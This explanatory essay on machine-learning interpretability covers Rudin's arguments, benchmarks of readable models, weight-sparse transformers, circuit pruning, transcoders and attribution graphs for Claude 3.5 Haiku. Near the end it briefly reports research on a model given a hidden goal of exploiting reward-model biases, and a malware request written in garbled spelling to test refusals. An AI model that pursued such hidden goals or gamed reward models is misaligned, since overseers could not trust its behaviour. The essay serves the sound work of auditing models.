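A readable model also shows only how it computes its own output. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for training GAMs and found that equally accurate models could show contradictory effects for the same input. Models that used very few inputs could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups of patients.

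### Imitating a model without replacing it

Rudin argues from cases like these that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is not an adequate substitute. She points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or so entries that COMPAS needs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge who can't see how the tool works may also not know that it ignores how serious the current crime is.

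Her main objection concerns surrogates, which are simple models trained to imitate the outputs of a complex model that still makes the decisions. A surrogate's explanation is false wherever the two models disagree. The same training, also called distillation, can instead produce a simple model that replaces the complex one. The simple model's rules are then the true reasons for the decisions, and any difference from the original affects only accuracy.

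Suppose a hospital has an opaque model with the asthma fault, and an engineer fits a surrogate to its decisions on 1,000 patients. The surrogate is a single rule that admits everyone aged 65 or over.

| Patients | Number | Opaque model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 500 | Send home | Send home |
| 65 or over, no asthma | 460 | Admit | Admit |
| 65 or over, with asthma | 40 | Send home | Admit |

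The surrogate and the system agree on 96% of patients. A reviewer who reads the surrogate finds a sensible rule that doesn't mention asthma, and approves a system that sends 40 people in danger home. Adding a rule about asthma would fix the surrogate, but it would remove only 4 disagreements per hundred patients, so the algorithm leaves it out if the engineer has set λ at 0.05 to keep the surrogate short. The rarer a fault is, the more likely a simple summary is to omit it. If the hospital had used the surrogate's single rule to make the decisions, it would have admitted all 40.

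High agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same inputs either. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a linear imitation can appear to use race even if the original model uses only those two. ProPublica's model therefore couldn't establish whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin suggests calling such imitations summaries of predictions, which is a fair description of their use. Researchers who trace language models with replacement models also have to account for differences between the replacement and the original.

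### Many equally good models

Rudin holds that when data comes in tables with meaningful columns, users such as hospitals and courts often don't have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

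Her theoretical explanation is the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model f in a class F whose loss L is within a small margin ε of that of the best model f*:

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and the tolerance ε is one percentage point, the set of good models includes every model with an error of up to 21%. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), such a set must contain a simple model if, roughly, the set is large and every good complex model has a simpler one close to it that behaves almost the same.

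In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin adds that noise enlarges the set of models with nearly the same error. For example, whether a particular person will be arrested again depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it almost perfectly, and a complex model's extra flexibility mostly fits accidents in the training data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb: if very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

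The weaker assumption, that a simple model always lies close to a good complex one, fails for the odd-or-even task, where no additive model comes near the right function. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take much more computation and expertise than training an opaque one. Rudin accepts this extra work for high-stakes decisions. She has proposed forbidding opaque models for such decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule she has proposed would make companies report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

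### Comparisons on tables of data

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark for testing such claims. It uses 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 in earlier studies to represent real prediction tasks. Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a model with a 400-point lead should win on about 10 datasets for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (2026) gives ratings for 99 entries as of November 2026. The last column below shows how much lower, on average, the best entry's error was on each dataset.

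| Model | Readable | Elo | Error of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% lower |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 17.1% lower |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% lower |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 22.7% lower |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% lower |

All of these entries except the first combine several tuned versions of the model. LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, though usually by a small margin, judging by the last column. The EBM does better than a random forest, which is not humanly readable. The results therefore largely support Rudin for the methods available when she wrote in 2018, provided that "simple" includes curves as well as straight lines.

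Foundation models are neural networks that their developers train in advance on a great many tables, and that then predict directly from a new table. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.90, a 20.6% lower error means an AUC of about 0.92, which could matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems no longer holds as a general statement about tables.

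How well readable models compare with complex ones also varies with the task. LightGBM should beat the EBM on 66% of datasets when the outcome is a category and on 89% when it is a number. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found a similar contrast among readable models alone, on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas performed best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly, but the rest did not rank consistently, as one would expect if many models were about equally good. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs remain competitive on small tables but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs at once.

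A fault can also raise a model's benchmark score. The pneumonia researchers tested their model on patients who had received the same care as those in the training data, so asthma patients in the test set also died less often. Repairing the asthma curve would probably have lowered the model's score while making it safer to use. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, trying more complex ones and measuring the difference. A team can then decide whether the gain is worth losing the ability to find faults like the one in the asthma curve.

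### Images and language

With images, the gap between simple and complex models is too large for that decision to arise. An additive model would need a curve for each pixel, but a single pixel reveals almost nothing about what the image shows. At the edge of a pedestrian's coat, neighbouring pixels differ, but either side can be darker, so the curve for each pixel is nearly flat. Pairwise terms could detect one edge at one position, but recognising a person depends on the arrangement of hundreds of edges that can appear anywhere in the picture. Similarly, a text model that adds up a score for each word can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

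Rudin's theory is consistent with this. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so there is little noise, and a very complex network can label almost every image correctly. Fewer models come close to that accuracy, so there is less reason to expect that one of them is simple.

She does think some interpretability is possible for images. Her example is a network with an extra layer that stores parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. In the tests she describes, such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The final sum is as readable as a scoring system, but the similarities come from many layers of ordinary units. A birdwatcher can therefore see that the network matched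 one head with another, but not which features made them alike. To make those layers readable, engineers have to change how they train the network, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero.

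## Can a neural network be trained to be simple inside?

A weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection, because it multiplies every activation by zero. If nearly all of a network's weights are zero, few paths lead from input to output, and a person may be able to follow them. Sparse weights should also discourage superposition, since a unit that helps represent many concepts usually needs many connections.

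Researchers first tried restricting activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes an activation function in which strong activations suppressed weak ones. More units came to represent a single concept, but the network still represented other concepts in the suppressed activations, which a later rescaling step, called normalisation, could make large again. Restricting one part of the network had moved the superposition instead of removing it, which is a reason to restrict the weights everywhere.

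### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code to be simple inside. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. These models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel, and most of the models had 2,048 channels.

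A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. An attention layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both take their inputs from the channels and add their results back to them. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, every neuron is connected to every channel.

Training a sparse one adds a step to the usual procedure:

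1. The program updates all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the largest ones, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It repeats both steps with new text and keeps fewer weights as it goes, until it reaches the target about halfway through training.

The program still calculates updates for the weights at zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, which helped a little more.

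Removing more connections from a model of fixed size simplifies its internal computation but makes its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has better predictions and simpler internal computation, because there are more possible connections to choose from during training and each neuron needs fewer of them.

### Pruning a model down to one task

Even a sparse model does many things at once. To study one of them, researchers look for the smallest circuit that can still do it. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a text string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

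They found the circuits by ablation. Their program ablates a node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel) by fixing it at its average activation over the training data. The node then carries no information about the current input. Trying every combination of nodes is impossible, so the program gives each node a number τ and keeps the node only if τ is positive. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

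loss on the task + c × number of nodes kept

Here c is a penalty for each node, like the penalty for each rule in CORELS. The model's weights stay fixed. A yes-or-no switch has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

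Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference arises because the comparison counts connections. In a dense model, any two nodes that can be connected are connected, so even a circuit with few nodes has many connections. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

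### How one model closes a quotation

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest, which closes quotations, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The computation begins in the first MLP layer, where two neurons respond to the token with the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

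An attention head, a unit of an attention layer, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. For each earlier token, the head multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from the earlier one (the key). It converts the products into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average a third number from each earlier token (the value). In this circuit, the query is always positive, the key is the quotation detector's output, and the value is the type of mark.

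Suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The opening mark's share of the attention is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or 97%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head's output is +0.97 or −0.97. The model predicts a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses nine. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find such a circuit without choosing a task first. When they checked the nodes on ordinary code, some had exactly one meaning, but others did not.

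### A mechanism that predicts errors

The second circuit predicts one closing bracket at the end of a list, or two if the list is inside another list. The model marks every opening bracket, an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model predicts two brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count. In the example below, each opening bracket has a value of 1, every other token has a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

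| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | Yes |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Yes |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket | No |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The unpruned model failed on long lists, and the error tracked the activation of the channel that holds the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The successful predictions are stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss after pruning, because they covered inputs the researchers had not used to find it.

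The account is still a simplification that omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have more than 1,200 connections between them. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. The circuit seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and later use the name to find that place again.

### Circuits that the model does not use

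Pruning can also find a circuit that performs a task differently from the full model. Drori's clearest example uses sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". In the sentences used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

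If both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits still gave the wrong pronoun almost every time when the genders matched, so anyone who read one of them would have learned a rule that the full model doesn't follow.

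Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The model had never learned the nonsense task. The pruning process had assembled a circuit for it from parts that normally do other things, by selecting which nodes to remove.

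Normalisation makes this easier. In the full model, many nodes may each contribute a little to an answer. A pruned circuit keeps only a few of these nodes, but pruning also removes most of the competing activity, so normalisation scales up what remains. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. The results therefore cast doubt on the pruning procedure and on small circuits as a goal, but not on sparse training. They also don't refute the bracket circuit, which predicted the full model's mistakes, as a spurious circuit would have been unlikely to do. The 16-fold figure is less secure because nobody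 has checked that the circuits for all 20 tasks match what the models do.

### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, without relying on circuits or tasks, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when each weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

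To test a rule, they left the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. The share of the damage this repaired is

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_off − L_full)

where each L is the loss of the model in that condition. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the full model, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.001 with the weight on only where the rule applies. The recovery is then 90%. They also did the reverse, with the weight on only where the rule did not apply, which should repair almost nothing. A weight passed if the rule recovered at least 75% of the damage, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The result also had to hold up on ten samples of text that had played no part in writing the rule.

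| Model | Weights set to zero in training | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | About 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | None | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. One neuron in the code model responded to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate rules, such as one for two-digit numbers and another for three-digit ones.

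Most nonzero weights still failed the test. It probably misses some that have a clear purpose, because the rules were short programs that looked at neighbouring tokens and couldn't express conditions such as "inside an open string". The percentages also varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models never changed. For traceability, a rule can help someone find when a weight matters, but it doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

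### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a table. Another is that, during training, many neurons stop responding to any input. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas even mid-sized open models now have tens of billions of weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones.

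They therefore hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. They trained the sparse model and bridges to make these translations accurate and to make hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, give the same output as the dense model alone.

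To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how the sparse model's channel for quote type would change if the mark were single, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", as though the line began with "while", but the effect was weaker. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model and a channel chosen by hand, so they show that a translated edit can work but not how often.

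Sparse models would also be useful without bridges if dense models had similar circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how easily comparing their circuits can mislead. They trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs. For each version, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in a circuit. They then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

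The overlap between the dense version and one with 75% of its weights at zero was 0.67, about the same as for two lists of ten heads that share eight. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both versions. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, almost exactly what chance would produce.

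The two versions may still solve the task in the same way, since the same method can end up in different heads. Sheng and Fu examined one example closely and found that both versions followed roughly the same path through different components. Some of their other conclusions, such as which training conditions led to larger circuits, held up under several extraction methods. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted and compared circuits, how they broke ties, and how much overlap would be expected by chance.

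Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the sparse model and work on the dense model's weights directly. They approximate a full table of weights W as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A × B

This puts a row of new units, each with only a few connections on either side, between the old inputs and outputs. The program optimizes A and B for accuracy on the activations the model produces when it processes real text. The method needed less than 1% of the data that rival methods use to train equally accurate replacement parts, and its circuits usually had fewer connections.

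Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 of the main weight tables in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, but had to retrain the nonzero values to keep errors from adding up. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B they replaced only one table, so nearly all of that model remained dense. Special units may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely using their MLP neurons as using the features that researchers extract with separate networks.

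### Interpretable designs for larger models

Other designs restrict neuron activity, which takes less compute than restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) gave each MLP layer 8,192 neurons but let only the eight strongest be active for any token. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe neurons from the passages that activated them most, and use each description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with equal loss and 50% for guessing. For a dense model with the same number of neurons, the figure was 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from limiting activity.

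A typical prediction in this model needed 12 neurons, but that figure is for one sentence at a time, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits had to work for a whole task. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same required a layer about 2.3 times as wide, which seemed a modest increase. But the model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for large models.

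The survey by Barez and colleagues covers two more designs. The first is an existing language model retrained so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. Its performance stays close to the original's, but only the attention becomes simpler. The second, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces the weight on each connection with a learned curve. It resembles a GAM with several layers, and researchers can plot the curves and sometimes turn them into a formula. It trains more slowly than ordinary networks, and no one has convincingly demonstrated it at the scale of large language models.

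The designs that have reached a larger scale make only the last stage readable. One of them works on images, where simple models fail. CLIP networks turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its caption. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) lengthened the list to 55,296 numbers and set negative ones to zero. After training on 2.2 billion pictures with captions, fewer than 1% of the numbers were nonzero for a typical input, and pictures with nonzero numbers in the same position tended to look alike.

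This version classified pictures as well as a dense one, with an average accuracy of 75.6% on six standard tests, compared with 75.1% for the dense version. It was slightly worse at finding the picture that matches a caption, perhaps because it concentrates on the main object and captions often mention several objects. The layers that turn pixels into the list remain dense.

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, applies a similar idea to text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic labeller to mark them in over a trillion tokens of training text. They then inserted a layer of these concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next token is the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts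 don't capture. As in a GAM, a person can read the contributions and reduce or remove one without retraining the model.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. In models trained with and without it, the layer lowered performance by a small amount that stayed constant over a thousandfold range of compute, and the larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training, so the models trained with and without the layer are better evidence that it lowers performance only slightly.

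If Steerling-8B gives a wrong answer, an engineer can see which concepts raised the answer's score and retrieve training texts related to them. But a dense transformer, which contains 96% of the parameters and wasn't trained to be simple, determines how active each concept is. To find out why a concept was active when it shouldn't have been, the engineer has to trace the transformer's computation.

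## Can the computation of an existing large network be traced afterwards?

Nearly all large models in use are dense, so engineers who want to know how one produced an output have to analyze a dense network. Its neurons are hard to interpret individually because superposition spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to translate the activations into a much larger set of units, called features. Each feature is rarely active and usually easier to interpret than a neuron. They then trace how the active features affected each other and the output.

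### Translating activations into features

In the example with "wheel", "rain" and "face", two units represented three concepts, each with its own arrow in the plane. Anyone who knows the arrows can work out which concepts are present, but in a real network nobody knows them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such arrows from a large sample of activations.

Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list z of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's arrow by the feature's value and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises the average of

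‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the activations and their approximation. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

If only "wheel" is present, the activations are (1, 0). With the right arrow, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz. For λ = 0.1 this is lowest at z = 0.95, so the penalty makes the concept look slightly weaker than it is. Newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only the few largest values, or by setting every value below a learned threshold to zero.

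The penalty can also favour the wrong features. "Wheel" and "rain" together give (0.5, 0.87), using two features whose values total 2. An SAE with a spare feature can give this combination its own arrow, which needs a value of only 1. The "wheel" feature then stays at zero although a wheel is present. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not respond to "short" because a feature for that word responds instead.

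### Building a replacement model

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a feature back through an MLP layer can therefore produce a circuit too large to study. Their transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

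Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the channels at one layer and contributes to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, one feature can represent all of them. The equations for layer ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

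Here x_ℓ is the list of channel values, E_ℓ is the encoder's table of weights, and a_ℓ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each D is a table of decoder weights from one layer's features to the output of layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the true output y_ℓ. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is a penalty summed over all features, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the overall size of feature i's decoder weights and c is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, each clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however strong it is. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

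The largest transcoder was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. The transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Even so, the predictions differed too often for the replacement model to explain the original's answers.

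They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, calculate the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output at each layer and token, and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. These corrections force the local model's output to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

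### Drawing the graph

With those values fixed, only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. The effects on a target add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature with a threshold of 2 receives 3.0 from "Dallas", 0.6 from "state" and −0.4 from an error term. The total is 3.2, so the feature is active, and "Dallas" is the main reason. As in the pneumonia model, anyone can check the sum, but these weights apply only to one prompt.

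An attribution graph contains all these effects, from the words of the prompt through the active features and error terms to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program calculates each node's influence on the output along all paths and discards the nodes with the least influence. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then read the passages that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group similar ones by hand.

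### How a model finds the capital of Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could first identify the state and then find its capital. The graph contains these paths:

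- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin
- Dallas → Austin, a direct shortcut

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

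In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, drew a new graph and found the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must have a step that goes from a state to its capital.

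Some of the other checks are weaker because the technique holds part of the network at the altered values, so certain effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But the tests do not measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

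Predictions from a graph can also be only partly right. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works out the last digit and the rough size of the sum on separate paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91.

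Lindsey and colleagues also traced an unwanted behaviour to its source. Other researchers had given a model the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model often added such verses, although nobody had trained it to write them.

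One feature responded to descriptions of these biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing the bias-related features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. An investigator needs this kind of trace, although the researchers already knew which goal to look for.

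### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes.

Many of the method's failures involve attention. The method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended, Haiku correctly chooses B, 1945. The graph shows the model copying the letter from the correct option, but it leaves out the more important step of how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

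Error terms cause other gaps because they have no inputs in the graph, so a path that leads back to one ends there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. Unusual inputs make this worse. When a user asked for password-stealing malware in garbled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms. The method may therefore fail in investigations of incidents, which often involve unusual inputs.

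A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Researchers found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin". To explain why the model invented an answer, they have to find out what suppressed those "can't answer" features.

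The features an SAE finds depend partly on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Retraining the SAE may therefore remove the feature that a trace link points to, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Finally, the replacement model may reach the same result by a different mechanism. For a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder compressed this chain into features at the first layer. If the original model works through the chain, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model computes its answer.

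Ameisen and colleagues measured how serious this problem is by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The correlation was 0.72. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but very different many layers later. Graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to test each one.

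### Standards for a traced explanation

Researchers have not agreed on what those tests should be. Barez and colleagues argue that papers use incompatible measures and often report only selected successes. They propose judging every explanation on five criteria. The Dallas graph does well on some and poorly on others.

| Standard | Question | The Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the calculated effects match those of real interventions? | The main effects went in the predicted direction |
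| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Error terms and attention remain unexplained |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed or a reworded prompt? | The Oakland prompt gave a similar graph, but both used the same transcoder |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Suppressing them changed the answer, but nobody measured whether they are sufficient |
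| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | It correctly predicted "Sacramento" |

Two of the measures of causal validity are simple ratios:

necessity = 1 − (score without the parts ÷ full score)

sufficiency = score with only the parts ÷ full score

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 20% with a circuit removed, and 56% with only that circuit working. The circuit's necessity is then 0.75 and its sufficiency 0.70. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on the same number of randomly chosen parts, since removing almost anything can do some damage. They say a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is that networks often have several routes to the same answer, as with Dallas and Austin.

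### A cheaper route through the weights

Barez and colleagues report that training the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took about 3,844 hours of H100 chip time. The transcoder's parameter count grows in proportion to L² + 3L, where L is the number of layers, so going from 20 layers to 40 multiplies it by about 3.7.

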